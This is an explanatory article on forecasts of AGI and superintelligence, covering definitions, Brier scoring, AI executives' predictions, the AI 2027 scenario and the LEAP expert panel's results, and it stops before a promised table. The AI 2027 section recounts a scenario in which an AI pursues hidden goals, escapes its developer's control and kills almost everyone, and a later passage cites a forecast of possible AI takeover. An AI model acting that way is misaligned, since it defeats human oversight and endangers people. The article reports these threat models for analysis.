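# Is superintelligence near? What AI executives, expert panels and critics say, and how their forecasts have held up

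## What is being forecast, and how a forecast can be checked

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that would far exceed the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that leaders of the main AI companies have predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Large panels of experts mostly expect it much later, though they also expect AI to change work and science well before then. Critics regard the company leaders' dates as marketing.

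Some of the disagreement is about the future, but much of it comes from people using one word to mean several things, or taking "probably not by 2030" to mean "no".

Five groups make these forecasts. Executives see unreleased models and their own research plans, and they also raise money on the strength of their predictions. AI researchers give their forecasts mostly through surveys, chiefly the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers 2,778 researchers gave to that survey in October 2023. Mixed panels combine AI researchers with economists, industry staff and policy specialists. The largest standing panel is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. Superforecasters have a record of unusual accuracy, and most of them finished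 in the top 2% in some year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored. Scenario writers describe one detailed path to advanced AI, with dates. The detail makes the path easy to picture, but each added step makes the whole story less likely to come true as written.

### Four terms, and where they part

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, loosely, AI that matches or beats skilled people across most cognitive work. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Morris and colleagues compared nine exact definitions in 2023, and the number has grown since.

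*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI with at least the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems on ten equally weighted abilities from a standard psychological model of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing. A score of 100% is AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories.

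The bar in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sits closer to the labour market. There AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. (A footnote to the same post gives the bar as "top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks, which is a good deal higher.)

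Others have used the term even more loosely. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once defined AGI as an AI able to generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reject this usage because the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task a human can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues against such definitions on the grounds that human cognition is not really general, and that leaving out physical tasks such as walking makes the word "general" even odder.

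Superintelligence is a higher standard than AGI. Most writers follow the philosopher Nick Bostrom in defining it as an intellect that far surpasses people in almost every field that matters. A system could equal a good lawyer and a good chemist without far surpassing every lawyer and chemist. Journalists often miss the difference. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* is about whether Mark Zuckerberg of Meta is right to call superintelligence "in sight", but it introduces "superintelligence or AGI" as a single thing.

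The researcher surveys use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace and colleagues defined it as arriving when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked respondents to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and to ignore tasks such as jury service where being human matters in itself. The definition includes physical work, and the same survey has separate questions on folding laundry and wiring a house. An older survey, by Müller and Bostrom, used the same term for something much easier to achieve, AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

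Transformative AI, unlike all of these, is defined by its effects. Karnofsky (2016) coined this usage for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, to mean AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because readers kept taking the term to mean something smaller, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human welfare and power across recorded history in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*. On these measures, the industrial revolution was a far larger change than the Black Death or either world war. For the same reason, *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) divides the idea into three levels and reserves "radically transformative" for changes on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

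Suppose a company sells a system that does 90% of the desk work in every office occupation better than 90% of professionals, but costs four times their wage. It has no body and cannot carry what it learns from one job to the next.

| Definition | Does the system meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AGI as LEAP defines it | Yes | It costs less than five times human labour, and physical work does not count |
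| AGI as a well-educated adult's abilities | No | Zero for long-term memory storage caps the score at 90% |
| HLMI | No | It is dearer than people and cannot wire a house |
| Superintelligence | No | It beats most professionals without far exceeding the best |
| Transformative AI | Unknown | That depends on what happens to the economy and to science |

AI could also be transformative while lacking many ordinary human abilities. Karnofsky imagines AI that reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments, and speeds up discovery enough to qualify. An executive's promise of AGI by 2028 and a survey forecast of HLMI in the 2040s could therefore both be right.

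### A timeline is a spread of dates

A timeline is a forecast of when some level of AI will arrive, and it is better stated as probabilities for several dates than as a single year. In LEAP's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI, as defined above, would exist before 2100. Assuming AGI does arrive before 2100, the median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

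Accounting for the supposition lowers the chances noticeably. Multiplying each figure by 80% gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These figures are approximate because the institute took the median of each answer separately. On this calculation, AGI becomes more likely than not in the later 2050s, so the summary "experts expect AGI by 2050" puts the date slightly too early.

"Median" also has two meanings. One forecaster's median is the value they think is equally likely to be too high or too low. A group's median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, so "the median expert" may be a different person on each question. A panel's median could be 2050 because every member said 2050, or because half said 2035 and half said 2065, and 2050 is the midpoint.

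LEAP is unusual in measuring both how much experts disagree and how uncertain each expert is. It asked experts what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The median forecast was 18%, with a quarter of the experts at 9% or less and a quarter at 30% or more. Each expert also gave a personal range, and the typical expert saw a 25% chance that the share would be below 9% and a 25% chance that it would be above 28%. Murphy and colleagues attribute 53% of the total variation on this question to individual uncertainty and 47% to disagreement. Across all questions of this kind, uncertainty accounts for 49% and disagreement for 51%.

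When a forecast spreads probability over many years, "not imminent" and "10% by 2030" are compatible. Someone whose median is 2050 may still think an early date is possible. The 2023 researcher survey gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, and a headline could have used either number.

A forecast of 10% is still a substantive claim, because it contradicts both the executive who is nearly certain and the critic who treats the chance as negligible. A low probability of a momentous event can be enough to act on, but it also matters how the forecaster arrived at the number. In 2016 Karnofsky estimated a chance of at least 10% that transformative AI would arrive within twenty years, and he wrote that this view was important to ranking AI risk as highly as his organisation planned to. He had high confidence only that the chance was at least 1%, and he suspected that most people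 who answer surveys on the subject do so off the cuff.

### Deciding whether it happened

Resolving a forecast means deciding, by rules fixed in advance, whether the event has happened. Without such rules, two people with opposite views can each claim afterwards to have been right. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, specifies beforehand which outcomes count, but it has still annulled about 8% of its questions, according to *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026).

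The rules can cover small details. Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* that later revisions to official statistics do not normally change a result, and that it may void a question if the facts remain unclear. The LEAP team had to drop a question about AI in school lessons because too many respondents had misread it.

A forecast about AGI is harder to resolve than one about the unemployment rate, because no agency publishes a measure of AGI. LEAP resolves it by vote, counting AGI as having arrived once more than half of the panellists agree that it exists. This gives the forecast a definite outcome, but also makes it partly a forecast of the panellists' opinions.

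For LEAP's first report, panellists estimated what share of the panel would, in 2030, pick "rapid" from three descriptions of AI progress. The average answer was 23%, which the report at first presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. These are different quantities, as the pseudonymous blogger titotal explained in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, and expects most of the panel to pick "rapid" if it happens and nearly a quarter to pick it even if it doesn't. Averaged over both outcomes, that panellist's best estimate is more than a third of the panel. The institute corrected its wording, but the question was three and a half pages long, at least one superforecaster admitted to misreading it, and nobody can now say which question the others thought they were answering.

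### Scoring a probability

After resolution, anyone can score the forecast. The usual tool is the Brier score, which Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised for the US Weather Bureau. For one yes-or-no question it is

Brier score = (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and over several questions one takes the average.

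If one forecaster gives an event a 10% chance, another gives it 60%, and it happens, the first scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 and the second (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.01 and 0.36. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25, which is a natural score to beat.

Published scores aren't always directly comparable, because some use Brier's original formula, which adds the squared gap for "yes" to the squared gap for "no". That doubles every score, so the scale runs from 0 to 2. Good Judgment Open still uses this formula, so a 70% forecast of something that happens scores 0.18 there and 0.09 by the formula above.

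Brier's worry was that forecasters would play the system, and the squaring is what stops them. If you believe an event has probability q but announce p, the score you should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

You can't control the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so you get the best expected score by stating what you believe. An executive who privately thought AGI by 2028 was 60% likely would expect a worse score from announcing 95% than from announcing 60%, even if the higher figure raised the company's share price.

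A single outcome cannot show that a probability was wrong. The forecaster who scored 0.81 may just have been unlucky, since events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. Bosse and colleagues point out that each question provides only one sample, so it takes many questions to tell a sound 70% forecast from a poor 60% one. By ordinary sampling arithmetic, it takes eighty or more before luck becomes an unlikely explanation for a gap of that size.

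Large errors show up sooner. If a panel gives ten unrelated events a 10% chance each and five of them happen, the panel's probabilities are probably too low, because the chance of at least five happening would be only about 1 in 600 if the forecasts were right. Brier found probabilities that were too high in a series of 85 rain forecasts. When the forecasters had put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained about half the time.

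Questions about AI are seldom unrelated. A year of unexpectedly fast progress pushes benchmark scores, investment and mathematical results in the same direction, so ten wrong forecasts may come largely from one mistake. The dates people most want to check are also decades away. The LEAP team therefore asks the same people short-range and long-range questions, and looks at whether those who do well on the first hold different views on the second. Nobody has yet been able to test whether skill at predicting next year's benchmark scores carries over to forecasts for 2050.

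## The case that superintelligence is a few years away or less

By April 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, according to *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues that gives dates for how AI might develop. The executives don't all mean the same thing by AGI, though, and several have since changed their dates.

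### What the executives have predicted

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In January 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported his view that AI could surpass human intelligence by 2027. That March, Anthropic told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei uses this phrase for something well above most definitions of AGI and close to superintelligence, except that it has no body. His *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do anything a person can do through a computer, better than the most capable people. It works alone for days or weeks at a time, and its owner can run millions of copies, each at ten to a hundred times human speed.

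That essay, from January 2026, put powerful AI "as little as 1–2 years away", and possibly much further off. It also contains Amodei's strongest claim, which Axios quoted in *Behind the Curtain* (2026): if the exponential trend continues, AI will be better than people at "essentially everything" within a few years. He added that the trend was not certain to continue, though it had held for a decade. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that powerful AI was likely if progress held for another year or two, which means mid-2027 to mid-2028. His expected date had therefore slipped by about a year since Anthropic's submission. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and he asked the whole industry to slow down.

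Hassabis makes a more modest claim, about AGI, but his dates have moved much further. In spring 2025 he still put it five to ten years away. The Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻 traced his later statements in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). In April 2026 he thought AGI was very likely within five years, in June he said three to five, and in October he told the Wall Street Journal two to three. The latest date in his range moved from 2035 to 2029 in about a year and a half.

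Two accounts of the October interview give different versions of his AGI definition, and the forecast is more demanding under one than the other. 澎湃新闻 reports that he defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* reports that he described human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, which is easier to meet. According to 澎湃新闻, part of his evidence was progress at his drug-discovery company, Isomorphic Labs. The company had not yet begun its first human trial at the time of the interview.

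In September 2024, Sam Altman of OpenAI called superintelligence possible in "a few thousand days". Two thousand days from then would be March 2030, and three thousand would be December 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that his company was aiming at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word", without giving a date. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, guessed in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single person by around the end of 2025. He has named later years since.

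Predictions about jobs are separate from predictions about AI's capabilities, even when the same person makes both. Amodei expects AI to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs over one to five years, but thinks AI more capable than everyone may be only one or two years away. The longer range for jobs leaves time for employers to reorganise around the technology. "Disrupt" is also vague, since a job can change a great deal without disappearing. An unchanged labour market in 2028 would therefore be weaker evidence against his forecast of powerful AI than it might seem.

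### The argument behind the dates

The case starts from scaling laws, the finding that AI gets predictably better as developers add computing power and training tasks. Amodei and his co-founders were among the first to document this trend, and he says it holds for essentially every cognitive skill they can measure.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) names four sources of the progress. Developers train models on huge amounts of text, then use reinforcement learning to reward good answers, let models think for longer before replying, and add software that lets them use tools and work through long tasks. In March 2025, Todd argued that all four would keep working through 2028, giving a significant chance of AGI by 2030. All four have kept working so far.

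A steady rise in test scores is good evidence that next year's scores will be higher, but weaker evidence about scientific judgement, which is hard to test. The argument depends on judgement improving along with everything else.

AI companies already use these skills on their own software. According to Amodei, AI was writing most of the code at the major companies by June 2026, though four years earlier it could barely write a coherent line. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) collects some figures from inside the companies. The tenth of OpenAI's researchers who use coding agents most went from using about $1,000 of them a day at the start of summer 2026 to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" over 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

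These figures mostly measure how much AI is used. A researcher can spend $7,000 a day testing bad ideas, and someone still has to decide which experiments are worth running. People in the field call this judgment "research taste", and whether AI can acquire it is the main uncertainty in getting from automated programming to automated research.

Patel, whose podcast often features AI researchers, thinks the gap is smaller than it looks. He points to mathematics, where AI went from failing at high-school competition problems in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little sign of AI asking powerful questions or founding new fields. Patel agrees but says this matters much less in AI research. Mathematicians value settled conjectures mainly for the new concepts they lead to, while an AI company wants a recipe that trains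 a better model and can test one by trying it.

He gives the example of the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Many people already knew that its central component, attention, was useful, and one AI researcher has told Patel that somebody could have combined the pieces two years earlier. On this view, the field is full of good combinations that nobody has had time to try. This is a plausible account of some past advances, but one example picked with hindsight can't show how many good combinations remain. Trying them also takes chips, and a million automated researchers would have to share the same supply.

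If AI takes over AI research, the arrival date of superintelligence depends on how much faster that research then goes. A commenter on the AI newsletter Interconnects reconstructs the reasoning. The commenter thinks it plausible, meaning a chance above 20%, that AI will fully automate research engineering within a few years. From there, human researchers without AI help might need about five more years to build AI that automates all of AI research. If AI help made research five times as fast, that work would take one year. If it made research only a quarter faster, the work would take four years, and the argument for superintelligence this decade would be much weaker.

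The last step in the argument goes from an AI that is superhuman at AI research to one that is superhuman at everything. Many people who agree with the rest of the argument don't accept this step. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, calls it the most important point in disagreements about superintelligence. Defenders treat general superintelligence as one more thing for the automated researchers to invent. Sceptics reply that the researchers would need data from fields outside AI where collecting it is slow. As Tadepalli points out, evidence that AI is speeding up AI research doesn't settle this, because both sides can accept it.

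The argument doesn't require AI to be good at ordinary office work first. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel concedes much of the point to a reader who had used AI at work and seen nothing like this. Patel had himself argued for a year and a half that current models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. But he claims that AI research is unusually well suited to the abilities they do have, so their poor performance at office work is weak evidence against his argument.

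### The scenario called *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, makes the argument in the most detail. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors include the forecaster Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, discarded the first version and started again, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

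In the scenario, companies in mid-2025 sell AI agents as personal assistants. The agents are unreliable and few people use them, but specialised ones begin to change programming and research. Late that year a fictional company, OpenBrain, is building the largest data centres in the world. It plans a model called Agent-1, trained with 4 × 10²⁷ calculations, 200 times the scenario's figure for GPT-4. During 2026 OpenBrain's AI speeds up the company's research by about half, and AI starts to take the work of junior programmers.

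In the scenario, China steals one of OpenBrain's models early in 2027. OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March and, by September, an AI better than any human at AI research. In October the public learns that this AI may be pursuing goals of its own. The story then splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain races on, reaches superintelligence by the end of the year and loses control of it, and the AI later kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down and rebuilds its models so that people can monitor them, but a handful of executives and officials end up with enormous power.

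The title of AI 2027 has misled people about its forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year (the mode), and they added a note in November 2025 saying that their medians had been somewhat later. The mode and median can be far apart when a forecast has a long tail. If someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 8% in 2030 and smaller chances in the years after, the most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative chance doesn't pass 50% until 2030.

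In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working on the scenario, and that changing the story would have been annoying. Other team members, including Alexander, had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. He suggested treating the scenario as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario", which would mean about a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that fast.

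### How the authors' dates moved

The team has revised its forecasts several times and changed the milestone it talks about most. An automated coder is AI good enough that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming. A superhuman AI researcher is a later milestone, reached when the company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the best human researchers without AI.

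| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Rapid self-improvement | Most likely year 2027; Kokotajlo's median 2028 |
| Turn of 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All authors: likely during 2027 |
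| November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

Automated coding comes before automated research, so the forecast at the turn of 2026 put the later stages at about 2030 or later. The forecast came from a model based on time horizons, using measurements published by METR, an independent evaluation group. A time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

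In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead explained in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* why they had brought the date forward. Kokotajlo now thought the horizon was doubling every four months rather than every five and a half, so that it would grow eightfold in a year rather than 4.5-fold. He also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months. The new measurements support the faster doubling, but he based the lower requirement on his judgement of one model.

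By August the team was unhappy with the method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They came to prefer a forecast based on how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. If AI makes a programmer 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5. They estimate how long this gain takes to double, which would raise the speedup from 1.5 to 2 and then 3, and extend the trend until it reaches the level of an automated coder. Their forecast dates moved slightly earlier.

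On 5 November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of the original scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%.

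They then tried several ways of forecasting when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Extending the recent improvement in research taste gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does gave late 2027, and extending staff reports of how much AI speeds them up gave mid-2028. They also kept only the simulated futures from their existing model that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027.

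The agreement between these methods is less impressive than it looks, because several of them rely on the same few months of data from one company. The February figure also comes from futures that were very unlikely according to the model. A miss that large may mean the model's structure is wrong, in which case selecting the runs that fit won't fix it. Lifland and colleagues call their analysis of what went wrong highly preliminary and say they reached no strong conclusions. Their forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development, although they want companies to slow it.

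### Who else holds the view

Expectations like Amodei's are common inside Anthropic. In August 2026 the company asked 1,334 of its staff and 10,980 US adults mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of the public. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, while 5% of US workers thought the same of their own work.

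The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, according to a Korean summary of the full report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). They also saw a similar link between AI doing more of their own work and higher unemployment. They disagreed about how fast AI would improve and how much time it would save. When the researchers put the answers into an economic model, the median staff member's answers implied US growth of 17.1% in 2030, and the median adult's implied 5.4%. Even the lower figure is about double the usual rate, so the public's answers also imply that AI will speed up growth.

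A system could make a Nobel-level discovery in chemistry and still be far short of superintelligence, because it could be poor at most other things. The survey is some evidence that Amodei's staff don't privately doubt what he says in public, but it can't show whether they are right. They see more of the technology than outsiders do, though they chose to work at the company and many own shares in it.

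In November 2026, several prominent people outside the AI companies moved their forecasts earlier. Earlier in the year, Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI, predicted very rapid progress and a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months.

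Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI, gives a little under a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. He complains that many converts to short timelines were late, because the companies had been describing the same acceleration for months before METR confirmed it. Most of the converts were reacting to the same METR report, so each one should not be counted as new evidence.

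The forecasts of believers and moderate sceptics are now fairly close. Late in November Kokotajlo debated the researcher Ege Erdil, who expects full automation only around 2040. Kokotajlo put the chance of AI more competent than any human expert arriving before 2029 above 50%, while Erdil put it at about 20%, according to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Their predictions for 2027 will be easier to check. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

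## What the largest standing expert panel expects

Even Erdil, the more cautious debater, expects much faster progress than the typical member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). He gave about a 20% chance that AI would be more competent than any human expert before 2029. When LEAP surveyed its experts in spring 2026, their median answers implied about the same chance of AGI, a less demanding milestone, by 2039.

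People who say most experts disagree with the company leaders usually have this panel in mind. How well the panel supports that claim depends on who answered and what they were forecasting.

### Who is on the panel

The Forecasting Research Institute asks the panel five or six questions about once a month and plans to continue for at least three years. The principal investigator is Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the institute's research director. The Economist, which covered the project, suspected that some of the grandest claims about AI came "with at least one eye on marketing" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

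Murphy and colleagues published the first results in November 2025. The 23 authors include Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournament research identified the first superforecasters, Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising AI hype, and machine-learning researchers at Stanford and ETH Zürich. Craig Falls and Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker for which Karnofsky wrote, funded the work. Open Philanthropy has long treated advanced AI as a serious risk, so any bias from its funding would probably make the forecast dates earlier, but the panel's dates are late.

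In the first three waves, 339 experts completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public also took part. The institute wanted the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. Ten of the computer scientists are among the 200 most cited authors in AI, and twelve panellists have appeared on TIME magazine's lists of the most influential people in the field. The policy specialists come from organisations as different as the AI Now Institute, which criticises AI companies, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI as a danger to humanity.

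The institute expanded its lists of experts several times, to 4,013 names, but only 280 of those people (7%) completed a survey. On the industry list, 57 of 1,640 did (3.5%). The other panellists came by other routes, such as recommendations from people already invited. Superforecasters joined at a much higher rate, with 60 of the 67 invited taking part.

A low response rate can skew a survey if the people who answer think differently from those who don't. Murphy and colleagues found two imbalances that might have skewed theirs. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement much concerned with the risks of AI, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who answered the first survey. Employees of top AI labs made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who answered. To correct for this, they weighted the answers so that the sample roughly matched the invitation list on these and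 other traits, such as age and experience. Answers from people with ties to effective altruism then counted for less than half as much as before, and answers from lab employees for about twice as much. The weighting hardly changed the headline results.

Weighting can't correct for a difference that nobody has measured, though. The lab employees who know most about unreleased models may be too busy to fill in surveys, or too worried about confidentiality, and doubling the weight of their colleagues' answers wouldn't add that knowledge. Only 20 of the original panellists worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The argument for short timelines relies heavily on what employees of such companies see at work, so this is probably the panel's most important gap.

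### How the panellists answer

Panellists answer yes-or-no questions with a probability. They usually answer questions about a quantity or date with three numbers: a middle value, a low value they think has a 25% chance of being too high, and a high value they think has a 25% chance of being too low. They also explain their reasons, which totalled 1.7 million words over the first three waves, mostly from the public.

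The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90. For the experts, that is seven or eight minutes per question, including the time to write an explanation. This is much better than the off-the-cuff answers Karnofsky worried about, but it isn't long for a question about the second half of the century.

The institute pays experts $2,000 for a full year of surveys and superforecasters $1,000. It also awards prizes for accuracy, calculated with scoring rules from the same family as Brier's. But the prizes can only reward forecasts that resolve while the project is running, so panellists have little besides conscientiousness to keep them careful on questions about 2050.

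Some panellists have dropped out. The second survey, in August and September 2025, had responses from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). The institute can still follow the same individuals over time, which isn't possible with a one-off survey.

### What the first three surveys found

Murphy and colleagues concluded that "the vast majority of LEAP forecasts fall far short" of the lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. They compared the leaders' dates of 2026 to 2029 with the panel's forecasts, many of which were for 2030.

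Most of this comparison was indirect. The closest match to the leaders' claims was the question about slow, moderate and rapid progress, whose meaning is in dispute. Many of the other questions were about how much people would use AI or invest in it. An expert could agree with Amodei about what the best models will be able to do by 2030 and still expect modest use of AI at work that year, because employers adopt new technology slowly. The conclusion is probably right about the typical expert, but the AGI dates that LEAP collected the following spring support it more directly.

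It is also a conclusion about the middle of a very divided group. Murphy and colleagues get their nearly even split between disagreement and individual uncertainty from a standard identity:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

The first term is large when individual experts are unsure, and the second is large when their forecasts are far apart. On the question about work hours assisted by generative AI, the standard deviation of all the forecasts combined is 5.7 percentage points for 2025 and 22 points for 2030. Disagreement between experts accounts for 35% of the variance for 2025 and 47% for 2030. This implies that the experts' central forecasts are typically about 3 points from the average for 2025 and about 15 points for 2030, so they nearly agree about current use but disagree about how fast it will change.

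The institute found little sign that the optimists were engineers and the doubters economists. It compared four professions in pairs on each of 68 forecasts, making 408 comparisons. Of these, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference at the 5% level, and chance alone should produce about 20. The small excess is weak evidence of real differences between professions, because the same people answered all the questions and many of the questions are related.

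The groups are fairly small, however, and opinions within each vary widely, so moderate differences between professions could easily have gone unnoticed. "Industry" also includes many people who don't work at a leading AI company, and the panel's results are compatible with much more bullish views inside one, such as those Anthropic's staff expressed in August 2026.

The public expected less progress than the experts did on most questions. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, and where they differed, they tended to expect slightly less progress.

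Combining forecasts usually makes them more accurate because individual errors partly cancel out. The classic argument for this assumes that forecasters judge independently and share no bias, as Murphy and colleagues note. LEAP's members read much of the same news, and the survey gives them the same background figures. If nearly all of them underestimate the pace of AI, the median will too.

### When the panel expects AGI

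The AGI forecast described earlier comes from the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it comes by then, a middle date of 2050. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, but expected AGI slightly sooner, with a middle date of 2047.

Multiplying each conditional chance by 80% gives the overall chance of AGI by that year.

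| Year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8–9% (interpolated) | about 7% |
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2057 or 2058 | 62.5% (interpolated) | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The interpolated rows are not LEAP's own forecasts. An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8), which is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. The 2030 row assumes that the first 25% is spread evenly from mid-2026 to the end of 2039. Someone who thinks AGI is more likely late in that period would get less than 7%, and someone who expects it either soon or not for a long time would get more.

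Even the rows for 2039, 2050 and 2065 are approximate, because the product of the medians isn't generally the median of the products. For example, one expert might give AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 10% chance of arriving by 2039. A second might say 95% and 25%, and a third 40% and 70%. The median answers are 80% and 25%, which multiply to 20%. But the experts' overall chances for 2039 are 8%, 24% and 28%, with a median of 24%. With other answers, multiplying the medians would give too high a figure. The institute could avoid this error by multiplying each expert's answers before taking the median.

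The dates summarise individual uncertainty, not how many experts expect AGI by a given year. Assuming AGI comes this century, the typical expert thinks there is a one in four chance that it will come by 2039 and a one in four chance that it will come after 2065. A minority could be confident of AGI by 2030 without moving any of the medians much.

Two features of the question could make the official date later than the technical achievement. The system has to be commercially available, so if a company kept its best model for its own research, that model wouldn't count. Most LEAP panellists must also agree that AGI has arrived, and some may take years to be persuaded. The panel may no longer exist in the 2040s, so a vote then is hypothetical.

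Still, these details can't explain most of the gap. In October 2026 Hassabis expected AGI in two to three years. If he meant AI with all human cognitive abilities, his definition is at least as hard to meet as LEAP's. The median expert's figures imply roughly a 7% chance of AGI by the end of 2030, which is low but too high to rule it out.

### How big the panel thinks AI will be

LEAP also asks how much AI will matter by 2040, using the forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. The figures below are the average probabilities panellists gave in spring 2026, as the Forecasting Research Institute reported them, with all levels below 8 combined.

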